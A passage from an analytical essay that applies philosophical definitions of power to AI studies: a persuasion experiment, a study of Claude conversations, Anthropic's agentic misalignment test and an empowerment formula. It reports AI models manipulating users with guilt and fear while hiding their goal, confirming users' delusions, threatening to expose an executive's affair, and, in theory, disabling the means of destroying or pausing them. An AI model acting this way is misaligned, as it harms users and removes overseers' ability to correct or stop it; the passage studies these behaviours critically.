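On investments, for example, 327 of 502 people switched when the model had instructions to manipulate, and 153 of 435 switched after reading the cards, so M = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Telling the model not to deceive reduced M only to 0.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance, as could the difference on public policy. The instruction to manipulate clearly made people more likely to switch only on supplements. Because the cards were slanted too, M measures the model's effect beyond that of another attempt at persuasion, and the model's effect compared with saying nothing may have been larger.

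The instructions did change how the model argued. Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. The checking model found at least one technique in 30.3 per cent of replies written with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of those written without them. These rates are approximate because the checking model agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

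More manipulation therefore did not reliably bring more influence. Conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear were less likely than others to end with the participant agreeing. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them mainly with people who were already resisting. The correlations cannot show whether the guilt or the resistance came first.

Both versions of the model hid their goal from the participants. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The average for investments was 3.8, whether or not the model had instructions to manipulate. For supplements it was 3.0 with those instructions and 2.7 without them. Many of the investors apparently did not suspect that the model was pushing them towards a particular fund. By the definition of Susser and colleagues,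 even the model instructed not to deceive may have manipulated them, if it exploited some weakness in how they decided. The experiment therefore had no fully honest model for comparison, one that announced which fund it wanted people to choose.

The participants kept all their options here too. Lukes's 1974 definition required that the influence harm their interests, but this cannot be judged because the researchers had invented the funds and supplements.

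The clearest lesson about who was answerable comes from the 8.8 per cent, where the model used these techniques without being told to. A company that gives a sales assistant a target and forbids it to lie cannot assume that it will persuade people fairly, and customers could reasonably ask what else the company did to ensure this.

### Users who hand over their judgement

Outside experiments, people often ask an assistant to influence them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

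Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and came back for the next one after each reply. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before sending it. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. In some conversations about being watched or persecuted, Claude told users that their suspicions were confirmed.

The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

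Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted in a way that did not reflect their values. One sign of such action was regret, as when people who had sent a message Claude drafted later said "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking an assistant's advice may never tell it.

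The distinction between potential and actual disempowerment differs from the one between having power and exercising it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has the potential to disempower a patient because he controls which medicines she can get and shapes what she believes about her health. If he persuades her to take a medicine that is good for her by her own standards, he has exercised his power over her without disempowering her. Actual disempowerment is closer to Lukes's 1974 definition of power, which counts only effects that go against the interests of the person affected.

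It also has Lukes's difficulty of telling what B really wants. Regret is reasonable evidence, but people also regret messages they wrote themselves. A man whose girlfriend leaves him after he sends a message Claude wrote might have written a worse one himself.

Because of that uncertainty, the study cannot provide a value for M in Dahl's formula. The study did not include a comparison group of similar users who had gone without an assistant. Claude most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, so some of them would have believed the same things anyway. M might be large for a hesitant user who asks whether she is imagining things, and close to zero for one who made up his mind years ago.

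Users who asked for orders could still ignore them, and an order that somebody has requested is not hidden. These conversations therefore involve neither a loss of freedom in Carter's sense nor manipulation in the sense of Susser and colleagues. They fit Connolly's definition better, because an assistant that confirms a delusion makes it harder for the user to recognise his own interests. That definition also requires somebody to be responsible. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than others, and developers commonly use such ratings in training. Anthropic now knows both facts about its own product, so even under the version of Kristjánsson's definition that requires knowledge, it is fair to ask the company what it has done about them.

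### Threatening to expose an executive

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would make threats by having them act as agents in a fictional company. In one scenario, Claude wrote to an executive and threatened to reveal his affair to his wife and superiors. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account. According to this excerpt, models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to blackmail people, spy for competitors or do similar harm when they had enough autonomy and faced an obstacle to their goals. Anthropic called this "agentic misalignment" and said it knew of no instance in real use.

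The scenario was artificial in ways that made blackmail more likely. It included a damaging secret and an imminent event that the model could try to prevent by threatening to reveal the secret. Real companies also have secrets and deadlines, but an agent that can act on both seldom encounters them together.

A test of this kind measures how often a model makes a threat, whereas Dahl's formula measures how much a threat changes what the executive does. A model that sent threats in half of all runs would have no power over an executive who ignored them, and even very rare threats could give a model a great deal of power over one who always gave in. Because the executive was fictional, the test could not measure his response, so it can show at most that the model attempted to influence him.

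For Carter, it also matters whether the model would carry out its threat. If it would, the executive could no longer both go ahead with his plan and keep the affair secret, so he would have lost that combination of options before he opened the message. If the model was bluffing, he would have lost no options. A researcher could test this by having the executive refuse and recording what the model did next.

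Blackmail works only if the victim knows about it, so this influence was not hidden. Unlike the employee with the false deadline, the executive can therefore report the threat and have somebody switch the agent off. The threat also meets Bachrach and Baratz's strict condition of clear communication, provided that the executive complies for fear of the penalty.

Anthropic's text describes the models as "independently and intentionally" choosing harmful actions. If this is literally true, the blackmail attempt would also meet the requirement of intention in Forst's and Abizadeh's definitions. But this wording presupposes that AI systems can have intentions, which is disputed, and the blackmail message alone does not settle the question. Dahl's formula and Carter's measure apply either way, and a responsibility account can still hold the people involved responsible. In a real company, whoever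 gave an agent access to the executive's secrets and his wife's address would have to explain why.

### A formula for human power

Each of these studies tests for harm after an AI system has acted. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes building systems that try to increase people's power from the start. Such a system needs a way to calculate how much power a person has.

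They count possible goals as options. A goal is a set of states of the world that somebody might want to bring about, and the system does not try to guess which one she actually has. For each goal g, it estimates the probability v(g) that she would attain it if she wanted to. Her power is then

W = log₂ [v(g₁)² + v(g₂)² + … + v(gₙ)²]

and the unit is the bit. A person who can be sure of attaining whichever of two goals she chooses has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and with four such goals she has 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. Someone with four goals, each of which she would attain only half the time, has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

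Suppose B has four possible goals for the end of the month, since she might want to have complained or not, and to have her job or not. If nobody would punish her for complaining, she could attain any of them, and she has 2 bits of power. If her employer is 90 per cent likely to dismiss her for complaining, she can still attain three of them, but her chance of complaining and keeping her job is only 0.1. Her power is then log₂ (3 + 0.1²), or about 1.59 bits. The likelihood of dismissal reduces her power by 0.41 bits, even if her employer has done and said nothing.

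This measure is close to Carter's count of combinations but differs in two ways. Carter counts only what other people would prevent, whereas B's power in bits would fall just as far if a natural cause had reduced the same probability. The formula also depends on what people know and how well they reason. If B wrongly believes that the deadline for claiming overtime has passed, she will not claim even if she wants the money, so her chance of getting it is low. The false deadline reduces her power on this measure, although for Carter she is still free to claim.

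The calculation does not include responsibility. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make this explicit in a revised version, where a person's ability to attain a goal may depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. They cite Lukes for the idea that attaining goals is a key aspect of power, but do not use his view that the powerful must be answerable. The formula measures B's power to do things. An observer could work out how much A affects that power by comparing B's bits under two of A's policies, but would have to decide separately whether A owes B an explanation.

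The two researchers also had to decide how to add up the power of different people. In the 2025 version, a person with an effective number X of attainable goals contributes −1/X to a total that the system tries to raise. If B goes from two attainable goals to one, her contribution falls from −0.5 to −1, a loss of 0.5. Her employer already has at least two, so his contribution starts at −0.5 or higher and always stays below zero. He can therefore gain less than 0.5, which is not enough to offset B's loss, however many attainable goals he adds.

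A system built this way would have a reason to make binding commitments. Heitzig and Potham have it assume that people expect the worst behavior it has not ruled out, so it can increase people's power by committing not to behave that way. They chose the assumption for this effect and do not claim that it is realistic. The system's reason to bind itself is much like Pettit's reason for wanting a master's power checked even if the master is kind.

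But the system might also deceive people to increase their power. Suppose ten employees would all be paid if they claimed together, and each is willing to claim only if she thinks the others will. An assistant could falsely tell each of them that the other nine have decided to claim. They all do, and all ten can now get their money. The researchers acknowledge that their system might plant such false beliefs about what others will do, and they suggest penalising it for doing so. They are unsure whether the behaviour is undesirable when it increases people's power overall. Forst would say the assistant exercised power over all ten, because it changed what they took to be reasons, provided it did so intentionally.

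There is little experimental evidence so far. In a small simulated grid with one simulated person behind a locked door, the system learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. The theoretical results are less reassuring. If people could either pause the system or destroy it, it would usually disable the means of destroying it and leave the pause button working, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If it placed a high enough value on its own help, it might disable the pause button too. It would then calculate that people had more power than before, even though they could no longer stop it.
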